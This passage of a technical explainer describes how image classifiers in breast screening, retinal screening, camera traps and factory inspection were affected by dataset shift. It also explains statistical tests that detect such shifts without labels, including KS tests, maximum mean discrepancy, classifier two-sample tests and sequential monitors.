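They then connected the system to two London services with 12 screening sites, from November 2023 to February 2024. It read 9,266 cases without influencing anyone's care. Each service had its own threshold, chosen from its own past cases, but those cases dated from 2016, and in 2023 the system flagged far more women than intended. In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), the developer set each centre's threshold using 10,000 cases from that centre, as it planned to do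 before any real launch.

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Human first reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| Human first reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Kelly and colleagues reviewed the figures after about two weeks. Follow-up results weren't available yet, so they used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy. They required the AI to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader. After they raised the thresholds using the newly collected cases, service 1 just met this rule, but service 2 failed it because its AI was still 5.3 points above the human readers. The human readers' rates also changed between the two periods, so some of the change in the AI's rate may reflect different women attending.

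The per-breast AUC was 0.98 on both the old and new data. The system still ranked breasts with cancer above healthy ones about as well as before, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

A small rise in scores can produce many more false positives with little or no change in the AUC. Suppose that healthy women's scores follow a bell curve, that cancers' scores follow a bell curve of the same width with a higher mean, and that 5% of healthy women score above the threshold. If every score rises by 0.36 standard deviations, 10% of healthy women score above the threshold and the AUC doesn't change. If only half the women's scores rise, perhaps because half the sites have new scanners, an AUC of 0.980 falls to about 0.978. That drop is too small to measure with the 73 cancers in the London data.

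New scanners were one likely cause. In the retrospective data, the system recalled 6.3% of 77,840 women imaged on an older scanner model, the Hologic Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of 4,692 women imaged on its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. The newer model supplied under 6% of the images from these two scanners, so thresholds based on data from that time probably reflected the older one. Kelly and colleagues also list changes in the patient mix and in the human readers, whose specificity had risen, especially at service 2.

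The mix of cases used to set a threshold can substantially change the false positive rate. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) used a simulation with three AI systems to compare thresholds set on only invasive cancers, or only in-situ ones (which have not spread into surrounding tissue), with thresholds set on a representative mix. The false positive rate ranged from 8.9% below to 41.8% above its expected value.

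The London shift was large enough to show up within two weeks, but a smaller one could easily have gone unnoticed. Both the AI's and the human readers' figures varied markedly from week to week. There were 73 cancers across both services, fewer than ten a week. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 points takes 150 to 200 cancers for each group of patients, so eight weeks of data included too few cancers even with all the women pooled.

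### One threshold for three makes of scanner

A shift that lowers the scores is harder to notice than one that causes too many alarms. The classifier raises fewer alarms and can appear to be doing well while it misses more cancers.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found an example in a Swiss screening programme that used scanners from three manufacturers. They ran ProFound AI, a commercial system that scores each case from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from 2022 and 2023. They chose the threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all the scanners together, which gave 23, and then for each scanner separately.

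| Scanner | Median score, all women | Median score, cancers found by screening | Flagged at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 75 | 23.5% | 37 | 12.9% |
| GE | 8 | 74 | 22.7% | 30 | 17.2% |
| Philips | 3 | 28 | 5.0% | 16 | 8.4% |
| All | 7 | 67 | 18.6% | | 12.7% |

Separate thresholds reduced the number of flagged cases by nearly a third, and the system detected about as many cancers as before. The system still flagged twice as many cases as the radiologists, who had sent 6.3% of the mammograms to a consensus meeting.

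The Philips scanner is the more worrying case. At the shared threshold, the system missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on this scanner, and it still missed eight with the scanner's own threshold. At the shared threshold it flagged 5.0% of the scanner's mammograms, fewer than the 8.2% that radiologists had wanted to discuss, so the result would have looked good to anyone checking only workload.

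Blum and colleagues conclude that performance on the Philips scanner stayed poor and that a programme may have to stop using AI on some devices. The evidence for a remaining gap is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Sensitivity was 77.1% on the Philips scanner and 87.8% on the Siemens one, but the margins of error overlap because there were so few cancers. They also chose the thresholds and measured their effect on the same mammograms, which tends to make the results look better for every scanner.

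They suspect that the system had seen too few Philips images in training. An executive at the company that makes it told them that most of the system's roughly six million training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic scanners. Differences in image processing are another possible cause. The company had licensed the system for all three scanners, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known that scores differed between scanners. The system wasn't making decisions about patients, so the misses harmed nobody.

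### A scanner software update in Scotland

In north-east Scotland, a software update on the scanners caused the shift. Another commercial system, Mia, was tested there on 55,916 screens from 2016 to 2019 that the local service had already read. All five of the service's scanners were Selenia Dimensions, the model on which Google's system had also recalled more women.

With the threshold its makers had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. The AUC was 0.95, so the threshold was again most of the problem. An earlier evaluation of Mia, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023), had found a specificity between 89.2% and 96.1% across several makes of scanner, compared with 52.7% in Scotland. The makers had previously calibrated Mia on Hologic scanners, but on an older model,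 the Lorad Selenia.

The evaluators then asked the makers for a threshold suited to the site. They plotted recall rates over time and found that the rate had jumped on four of the scanners, on a different date for each. The technical details stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the scanner's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed, but its monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% with the old version and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new one.

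This is unusually good evidence about the cause, because a change in the women attending, or in the season, would probably have affected all the scanners at about the same time. The update did not impair the human readers, and the first reader's specificity was 95.1% before it and 95.6% after.

The makers supplied a separate threshold for each software version, which reduced Mia's recall rate to 13.0% on screens not used to set the thresholds. That was still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%, but Mia also flagged more of the 303 cancers (277, compared with the first reader's 261).

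Scanner software can have this effect because manufacturers process the raw signal into a picture in different ways. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (2025) notes that the NHS screening programme doesn't routinely store the unprocessed images because of the cost. A hospital therefore can't reprocess old mammograms in the new style to test a classifier on them. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, instead compared scanner settings using images of a standard test object, which UK sites already take for quality control.

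In 2023 the Scottish service used Mia on current patients. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that the service paused all changes to scanner hardware and software during the study. Mia's makers recommended recalibrating it beforehand, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the researchers kept thresholds derived from the earlier data. Mia recalled 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier evaluation. De Vries and colleagues suggest that ordinary variation or another software change between the two studies could explain the difference.

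Mia was still useful with the old thresholds. Other staff reviewed the cases that it flagged but the two human readers had passed. These reviews led to the diagnosis of 11 cancers beyond the 106 found in routine screening of 10,889 women. Staff reviewed 1,345 cases, most in under 30 seconds each.

### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

In the mammography cases, a shift produced wrong recommendations. A shift can also cause a classifier that checks image quality to give no result. This happened when Google tried out a system for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, at 11 clinics in Thailand.

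Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. Google's system gave a result in less than ten minutes and had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. But its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject pictures below a set quality. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

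Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean taking time off work. Some nurses were frustrated because they thought the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing them.

Google's researchers learned of the problem by visiting the clinics over eight months, watching nurses at work and interviewing them. Accuracy figures alone might not have revealed it. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) describe a conflict between the system's image-quality standards and the pictures that clinics with few resources could produce. In response, eye specialists began to review rejected photographs together with the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every such patient (Beede 2020, *Healthcare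 AI systems that put people at the center*).

A later report from the Thai programme, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), covered 7,651 patients at nine sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked each image. The system found 91.4% of these cases, while the specialists found 84.8%.

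These results are compatible with the complaints from the clinics, since a classifier can be accurate on the images it accepts and still fail to give many patients an answer. In the later study, the system and the clinics' procedures referred 31.5% of patients. This figure combines suspected disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it is unclear how much of the workload came from the photographs.

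Poor photographs also occur outside Thailand. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes research at Temple University in Philadelphia in which photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. Equipment also varies. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022) used images from the Thai national programme, taken with cameras whose resolutions ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels.

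### Camera traps over the months

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. They care less about a classifier's average performance over many cameras than about whether it will work at a particular site next month.

Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, assembled images from 546 camera traps, each with at least six months of pictures. They tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on biological images and text that can recognise over 800,000 species, without further training. They gave it the list of species expected at each site. Its accuracy, averaged over species so that common animals didn't dominate the score, was more than 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

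Dataset shift accounts for only part of this spread, because some sites have species that are harder to tell apart. Still, the spread shows that the owner of one camera can learn little from a single accuracy figure.

Retraining a model on the site's own pictures, the natural response, can make it less accurate. Jeon and colleagues divided each camera's pictures into periods of about a month, retrained the model on all the labelled pictures up to a given period, and tested it on the next. Simple retraining made the model worse at all 20 cameras for which they list individual results, and its average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. At the worst site, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%.

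They identify two causes. A camera photographs only the animals that turn up, so one month's pictures may include hundreds of one species and a handful of another. The site also changes as plants grow, seasons turn and animals move, so last month's pictures are a poor guide to next month's. Adjusting fewer of the model's weights and compensating for rare species raised the average to 82.2%.

The experiment simulated a deployment using archived pictures that people had already labelled. It was probably easier than real use, because Jeon and colleagues kept only pictures that showed a single species and in which a detection program had found an animal with high confidence. In real use, someone would also have to label each month's pictures before retraining could start.

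People who build camera-trap classifiers expect them to lose accuracy at new sites. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for 31 classes of UK wildlife, warns that its test results don't show how well the model will work with a new site, camera or season. It adds that headline accuracy routinely drops when a model is first used somewhere new, because models learn features of the cameras as much as features of the animals. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) calls for tests at unseen sites before anyone relies on a model in the field.

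### Glare on the factory floor

Factory owners, unlike ecologists, can change the scene to suit the classifier. Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, describe a system at the Silverline kitchen appliance factory in Turkey. A robot arm moves a camera over the glass and metal surfaces of cooker hoods, and a neural network marks regions that look defective.

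The factory's strong overhead lights caused reflections and shadows on the hoods, which made the network less accurate. The engineers added lamps, moved others to spread the light more evenly, and fitted a polarising lens to the camera. They also added pictures taken under the new lighting to the training set. They had to adjust the lighting several times because workers needed bright surroundings, while the camera needed soft, controlled light.

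Afterwards, the network's accuracy was about 85% against ground-truth inspections. Most of the remaining errors were false alarms on white hoods, where the network classified the lit icons on the control buttons as defects. The factory accepted these false alarms because an operator checks every region the network flags. Ünal and colleagues give no accuracy figure from before the changes, so it is unknown how much the glare had reduced accuracy or how much of the loss the engineers recovered.

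There is even less evidence from other industrial settings. *A Two-Stage Detection-Tracking Framework for Stable Apple Quality Inspection* (2026) notes that models trained on orchard images often do worse in processing plants, where the light, background and fruit arrangement differ, and that few studies have examined how such models behave on industrial conveyor belts. The fabric classifier described earlier has a measured result, but it comes from archive swatches, not a production line.

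### Why so few cases are published

Ünal and colleagues say that engineers usually report deployment problems such as lighting and incompatible software only internally. A factory gains little by publishing its inspection errors, and a competitor or customer might use them against it. Failures that nobody noticed can't be published, and it is harder to notice that a classifier is missing defects or cancers than that it is raising too many alarms.

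Most of the recorded cases are medical, partly because medicine has better ways to detect failures. The London team could compare the AI's recall rate with a human reader's on the same women, and cancer registries eventually reveal many of the cancers that both missed. Images from a camera trap or a conveyor belt usually have no second reader. Hospitals also tend to run formal studies before they adopt a classifier, and nearly all the medical cases here come from such studies. Most of these studies kept the AI from affecting patients' care, so they more often document what would have gone wrong than harm that occurred.

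Most of these accounts come from researchers who went looking for a shift or stumbled on a striking one, so the accounts don't show what share of deployed classifiers is affected. Some large deployments have gone well. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) pooled six studies comparing recall rates with and without AI, and found no clear overall change. With AI, recall fell by 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The review attributes such differences to where each programme set its threshold and how it resolved disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. A rise in recall is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the images have changed.

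Evidence from real use is weakest for satellite mapping and road cameras. The measured losses for satellite images come from archived benchmarks such as the one in WILDS, and neither field has a published case as well documented as the Scottish software update.

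## How can a shift be detected without labels?

Scottish evaluators of the mammography system Mia noticed a shift by plotting its recall rate for each scanner over time. The two-sample test is a more general tool that measures how plausible it is that two sets of data came from the same distribution. Developers use it to monitor a classifier by comparing incoming images with images from before deployment, without needing labels for the new ones.

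Covariate shift and label shift both change the mix of images, so a two-sample test can detect either. It can't detect a concept shift that leaves that mix unchanged. Detecting a shift also doesn't show that the classifier has become less accurate, because many changes in the images are harmless.

### The procedure step by step

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe monitoring as a comparison between a reference distribution and the distribution in a recent window of data. For images, the comparison has five steps:

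1. Choose a reference set, typically 1,000 or 2,000 images from validation.
2. Collect a window of incoming images, say the latest 500.
3. Reduce every image in both sets to a few numbers, using the same function for all of them.
4. Compute a statistic, a single number that grows as the two sets move apart.
5. Raise an alarm if the statistic is larger than chance would usually produce.

The reference images should not come from the classifier's training set, as Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) point out in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*. A network fits its training images more closely than new ones, so its outputs would differ between the two sets even without a shift. Developers also have to decide whether to keep the reference set fixed. If it moves forward with the stream, each month may look much like the month before even as the images drift a long way over a year. For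 this reason, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a fixed reference set, which requires a calibration period before monitoring starts.

A permutation test can supply the threshold in the last step. If nothing has changed, the tags "reference" and "incoming" are interchangeable. A program therefore pools the two sets, then shuffles the tags and recomputes the statistic 1,000 times. If 12 of the shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large without a shift, is (12 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.013. This is below the usual significance level of 5%, so the test raises an alarm.

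The shuffling has to keep related images together. The four images in a mammography exam resemble each other because they show the same woman. Shuffling them separately would make chance differences look smaller than they are and cause too many false alarms, so Roschewitz and colleagues shuffle whole exams. A burst of camera-trap pictures of one animal would also need to be shuffled as a group.

### Pixels, representations or outputs

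A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Comparing images directly by these numbers works poorly, because the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images has little to do with their content. Two photographs of the same badger can be far apart by this measure if the camera moved slightly between shots.

One alternative is to compare representations. A network has usually reduced an image to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers by its last layer. Roschewitz and colleagues reduce these further to 32 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the numbers vary most. The other is to compare the classifier's outputs, which are its probabilities for each class. Obtaining these takes no extra computation because the classifier already produces them.

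Every dimensionality reduction discards information, and the shift may be in the discarded part. Cobb and Van Looveren warn especially about using representations from the classifier being monitored. Training encourages a network to discard information that doesn't help it tell the classes apart, but that information may matter after a shift.

### Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the outputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of single numbers. Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference images with a score of at most z, and F_new(z) the same share for the incoming images. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

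Z = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

A classifier that assigns five grades of diabetic retinopathy outputs five probabilities per image, so it needs five tests, one for each probability. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

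With 1,000 reference images and 500 incoming ones, a gap must exceed about 0.089 to be statistically significant at the 1% level. If the classifier assigns a probability of at most 0.3 for moderate disease to 80% of the reference images but only 70% of the incoming ones, the gap is at least 0.10, so the monitor raises an alarm.

The correction is conservative because class probabilities add up to 1, so the five tests partly repeat each other. The actual false alarm rate is usually below 5%, and some real shifts go undetected as a result. Testing numbers one at a time also misses changes in how they combine. In the pet photographs described earlier, half the animals were cats and half the pictures were taken indoors. If the cats were instead photographed outdoors and the dogs indoors, both proportions would stay at one half, and separate tests of animal and setting would not detect the shift.

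### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole representations at once, so it can detect changed combinations. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two representations a and b are:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between images a and b. The kernel is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and a common choice is the median distance between images in the pooled data.

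Let x_1, …, x_m be the reference images and x'_1, …, x'_n the incoming ones, all reduced to representations. The usual estimate is

MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(x_i, x_j) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(x'_i, x'_j) − [2 / mn] Σ k(x_i, x'_j)

where the sums within a set leave out the pairs of an image with itself. In words, this is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the window, minus twice the average similarity across the two. If both sets come from the same distribution, an image is as similar to the other set as to its own, and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60 within the reference set, 0.62 within the window and 0.58 across, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.16 = 0.06. A permutation test then shows whether 0.06 is unusual.

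With this kernel, MMD can detect any difference between two distributions of representations, given enough images. It compares every pair of images, so the computation grows with the square of the number of images. A reference set of 2,000 and a window of 500 make 3.1 million pairs.

### A classifier that guesses the source

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analysed a test that replaces the fixed kernel with a trained network. The test tags equal numbers of reference images 0 and incoming images 1, shuffles them, and holds some out. It trains a second classifier on the rest to tell the two sources apart, then measures that classifier's accuracy on the held-out images. If the sources don't differ, the classifier should be right about half the time, so accuracy significantly above that is evidence of a shift. The same kind of classifier supplied the importance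 weights in the wildlife example.

Guessing gives a known distribution, so the test needs no shuffling. With n held-out images, the accuracy under guessing is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). Suppose the source classifier is right on 290 of 500 held-out images, an accuracy of 0.58. The standard deviation is

√(1 / (4 × 500)) = 0.0224

and the result is (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.0224 = 3.6 standard deviations above chance. Guessing would do this well about once in 6,000 tries.

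An accuracy of 58% is strong evidence of a difference, but not of a large one, since the classifier gets the source wrong for 42% of the images. Accuracy is easier to interpret than MMD, whose value of 0.06 has no obvious meaning. The held-out set must be balanced, though, because with 400 reference images and 100 incoming ones, a classifier that always answered "reference" would be right 80% of the time.

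Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derived the test's power, the probability that it detects a shift that is really there. If the source classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε and the significance level is α, the power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true accuracy of 58% and a level of 5%, 500 held-out images give a power of 97%, and 100 images give 48%. If the true accuracy is only 52%, a power of 80% takes about 3,900 held-out images.

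Images used to train the source classifier cannot be used to test it. A more flexible network can find subtler differences but needs more training images. Roschewitz and colleagues also object that the method requires training a new network for every window, which makes it awkward for continuous monitoring.

### An early comparison on small images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran the first broad comparison of these tests on images. They simulated ten kinds of shift in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 by adding noise, rotating and zooming images, removing examples of one class, and combining these changes. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that four of their methods detected at the 5% significance level.

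| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on the classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on the representations of an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier that guesses the source | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the image classifier's output probabilities performed best overall, which surprised the researchers because the Bonferroni correction is so conservative. The classifier trained to guess which dataset an image came from performed badly when there were few images, since half of them were used to train it.

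The strength of the shift mattered more than the choice of method. With 10,000 images, the KS tests on outputs always found heavy noise but found the faintest noise only 10% of the time. With 1,000 images, the detection rate was 54% when a shift affected a tenth of the incoming images and 84% when it affected all of them.

*Failing Loudly* also found a difference between MNIST's original training and test sets, which are usually treated as random samples from the same collection. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, and the test sixes are more open. The difference is harmless, but it shows that a test with enough images will detect differences that don't matter.

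In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reran some of the KS and MMD tests and came within 3 to 5 percentage points of the original detection rates on average. Their breakdown suggests that results on simple images overstate how well the methods work. When images and class frequencies changed together, tests on 1,000 images detected every shift on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10.

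### Tests on 130,486 retinal images

Shifts in a clinic are usually subtler than added noise. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) tested the three methods on changes in the patient population and in image quality. It used 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients at several California hospitals, with records of image quality and each patient's sex, ethnicity and other eye diseases.

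First they trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy and measured its sensitivity to disease that needed referral. Sensitivity was 0.66 overall, but ranged from 0.50 for Native American patients to 0.79 for Indian patients. The 0.50 is imprecise because it comes from 261 test images, of which roughly 45 (inferred from the published accuracy) showed such disease. Even so, the gap is large enough that a change in the mix of patients could noticeably change how many cases the network misses.

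They then simulated shifts by filling the incoming set with a single subgroup, such as patients with other eye diseases (co-morbidities) or images of merely adequate quality. The reference set stayed mixed. The classifier that guesses the source, a ResNet-50, detected the image-quality and co-morbidity shifts every time with 1,000 images from each side, 500 for training and 500 for testing. With 1,000 training images from each side, Koch and colleagues reduced the number of test images to see when detection would fail:

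| Shift | 10 test images | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with co-morbidities | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Only adequate-quality images | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Only one ethnicity | 39% | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Only female patients | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The detection rate in the last row is no better than the 5% false alarm rate. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and the source classifier needed 30,000 training images from each side to detect this shift 79% of the time. A clinic taking 100 photographs a day would need about ten months to collect that many. The delay would have done little harm in this case, since the grading network's sensitivity was 0.66 for both sexes.

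Shifts towards groups that were rare in the reference set were easier to detect. Latin American patients supplied 69% of the training images, so a shift to Latin American patients alone changed the mix less than a shift to any other group. Only the source classifier detected that shift, with 2,000 training images.

The other methods were weaker overall. KS tests on the grading network's outputs detected the co-morbidity shift with only 100 test images and needed no training on incoming images, but they missed shifts that barely changed the outputs. MMD with a trained kernel detected the image-quality shift 42% of the time with 500 test images. It used smaller images because of memory limits, but the source classifier still reached 98% at that size.

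These results reverse the ranking that Rabanser and colleagues found, probably largely because Koch and colleagues used a strong network for the source classifier and trained it on hundreds or thousands of images. When they replaced the ResNet-50 with a four-layer network, detection of the image-quality shift fell from 100% to 18%. If a source classifier finds no difference, it may therefore be too weak to detect one.

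### Why judging images one at a time misses a changed mixture

Many monitoring tools examine each image separately and flag those that look unlike the training data. They are useful for detecting an image taken with the lens cap on, or a photograph of a foot sent to a retinal classifier, but not a subpopulation shift, because every incoming image is of a familiar kind.

In Koch and colleagues' data, 40% of the reference images were of adequate quality, while all of the incoming images were after the simulated shift. Each incoming image resembles thousands of reference images, so a detector that judges images one at a time has no reason to flag any of them. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), an earlier paper from the same research group, reports that such detectors cannot find subgroup shifts.

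Suppose a detector reacts slightly to quality, flagging 1% of the better images and 4% of the adequate ones. The share of flagged images would rise from 2.2% to 4%, or from 11 to about 20 in a window of 500 images. That count might reveal the shift, although no single flag would. Comparing the count with one from a reference set is a two-sample test, though a weak one.

Single-image detectors can also struggle when the images really are of a new kind. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) describes a network trained to classify land types in aerial photographs. Its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on a collection from another source. Six single-image detectors separated old images from new ones with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77. At a true-positive rate of 95%, their false-positive rates were at least 83%. Some window-based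 tests did much better, and one had a consistently high detection rate with windows of only 16 images.

The two approaches complement each other. A window test may miss five infrared pictures among 500 ordinary ones, but a detector that checks each picture might catch all five.

### Telling the types of shift apart

Users need to know which type of shift a monitor has detected, because the remedy for label shift can do harm under covariate shift. Roschewitz and colleagues found a way to distinguish the two without labels, using the fact that outputs and representations respond to different changes.

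When a disease becomes more common, the classifier gives more high scores, so KS tests on its outputs detect the change well. A new scanner or a different mix of men and women may barely change the outputs but still show up in the representations. On mammograms from 250 exams, output tests detected 25% of the simulated scanner shifts, while most representation-based tests detected at least 80%. On chest X-rays, output tests detected fewer than 5% of the shifts in patients' sex.

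Representations from self-supervised networks worked best. These networks are trained without labels, for instance to recognise that two altered copies of a picture are the same picture. Because they aren't trained for a particular task, they are less likely to discard details. A self-supervised network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs did as well on chest X-rays and mammograms as one trained on medical images, and sometimes better.

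The method first runs KS tests on the classifier's outputs and MMD on the self-supervised representations, with a Bonferroni correction across all of them. If there is an alarm, an algorithm estimates the class frequencies in the incoming window from the classifier's outputs, and the researchers resample the reference set to match. For example, if 4% of the reference images show pneumonia and the estimate for the window is 20%, they draw a new reference set with 20% pneumonia and run the tests again.

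| Result after matching the class frequencies | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Representations no longer differ | Label shift only |
| Representations still differ, but a difference in the outputs has disappeared | Covariate shift and label shift |
| Representations still differ, and matching did not remove a difference in the outputs | Covariate shift only |

Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, with shifts they created by resampling. With windows of about 500 images, the method correctly identified pure label shift 91% of the time on average and pure covariate shift 87% of the time. It identified simultaneous changes in prevalence and the proportion of male and female patients 75% of the time.

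The weak point is the estimate of class frequencies, which assumes pure label shift and can be wrong under covariate shift. After the software update in Scotland, Mia's scores rose although the women being screened had not changed, and much of that rise would have appeared in such an estimate as extra cancer. The second round of tests gives some protection, because adding cancers to the reference set would not make it look like images from the new software. The simulated changes in prevalence were also large, such as from 4% to 20% on chest X-rays. In breast screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, a doubling of prevalence would add only a few cases to a window of 500.

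The method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, since both are covariate shifts. Finding which attribute changed takes further work.

### How large should the window be?

A larger window detects smaller shifts but takes longer to fill. A drone that takes a picture every second fills a window of 64 images in about a minute. The two London breast screening services would have filled a window of 500 in roughly five days. A rural camera trap might need a season. Almansour and Tonguz also count the time needed to compute the test, which matters on a drone that must react within milliseconds.

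Developers can choose the window size by simulation before deployment. They resample validation images to recreate the smallest shift they want to detect, such as a rise in dim photographs from 40% to 60%, and increase the window until the test detects it often enough. The retinal results suggest starting with several hundred images to detect a visible change in patients or image quality, though a window of that size will probably miss subtle changes.

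When only a few images are available, a test can focus on the changes that matter for the task. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes the Detectron, which trains additional classifiers to agree with the deployed one on data from the training distribution and to disagree with it on the new images. If they can disagree far more on the new images than on held-out images from the training distribution, the training data did not determine how to classify the new images. The method outperformed earlier tests, particularly with as few as ten images.

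### False alarms from repeated tests

A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test. A clinic that tests a new window of images every week for a year runs 52 tests and should expect two or three false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 93%. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% per test reduces the yearly chance to about 5%, but makes real shifts harder to detect. In the earlier example, where the source classifier has a true accuracy of 58% and there are 500 held-out images, the power drops from 97% to 69%.

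Many monitors drop the oldest image and test again each time a new one arrives, so consecutive tests use almost the same data. If one test finds no shift, the next probably won't either. Cobb and Van Looveren found in simulations that, with this overlap, the false alarm rate per test was orders of magnitude lower than the nominal level. The monitor is therefore far less sensitive than its users intended, and they cannot tell by how much.

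The recommended threshold changes over time and is set by simulating many streams from the reference images, to keep the chance of a false alarm the same at every step. If that chance is one in 10,000, a monitor that checks after every image raises a false alarm once per 10,000 images on average. A clinic can weigh that rate against the effort of investigating each alarm.

Poor sampling can ruin the calibration. Pullu and colleagues ran several tests on an online shop's table of 137.5 million rows after inserting artificial changes. The KS tests raised an alarm in every window, changed or not, and an MMD test did so in 98% of the unchanged ones. The researchers attribute the KS failure to columns of identification numbers and to different sampling rules for the reference set and the windows. A faster version of MMD, with a threshold set on windows known to be unchanged, had a false alarm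 rate of 3.2%. The data were tabular, but an image monitor would have a similar problem if its reference set came only from a clinic's morning patients and its windows from the whole day.

### Monitoring as a series of bets

Sequential tests can check for a shift after every image while still controlling false alarms. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that resembles gambling. Each new image gets a score for how strange it is, and its p-value is the share of images so far that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

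An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the p-values will be low. Each image multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, where p is the image's p-value. A strange image with p = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Without a shift, the multiplier averages 1, so the gambler can get rich only by luck. If the images become stranger, the wealth grows. With p-values stuck at 0.3, it would pass 100 after 26 images. In practice, the gambler spreads the money over several bets, including one that p-values will be high.

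The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a chosen value c. If no shift occurs, Ville's inequality guarantees that the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/c, however long the monitoring lasts. With c = 100, that probability is at most 1%. This guarantee makes the monitor slower to react to a shift, so Prinster and colleagues also offer a version that guarantees only an average of at least c images before a false alarm.

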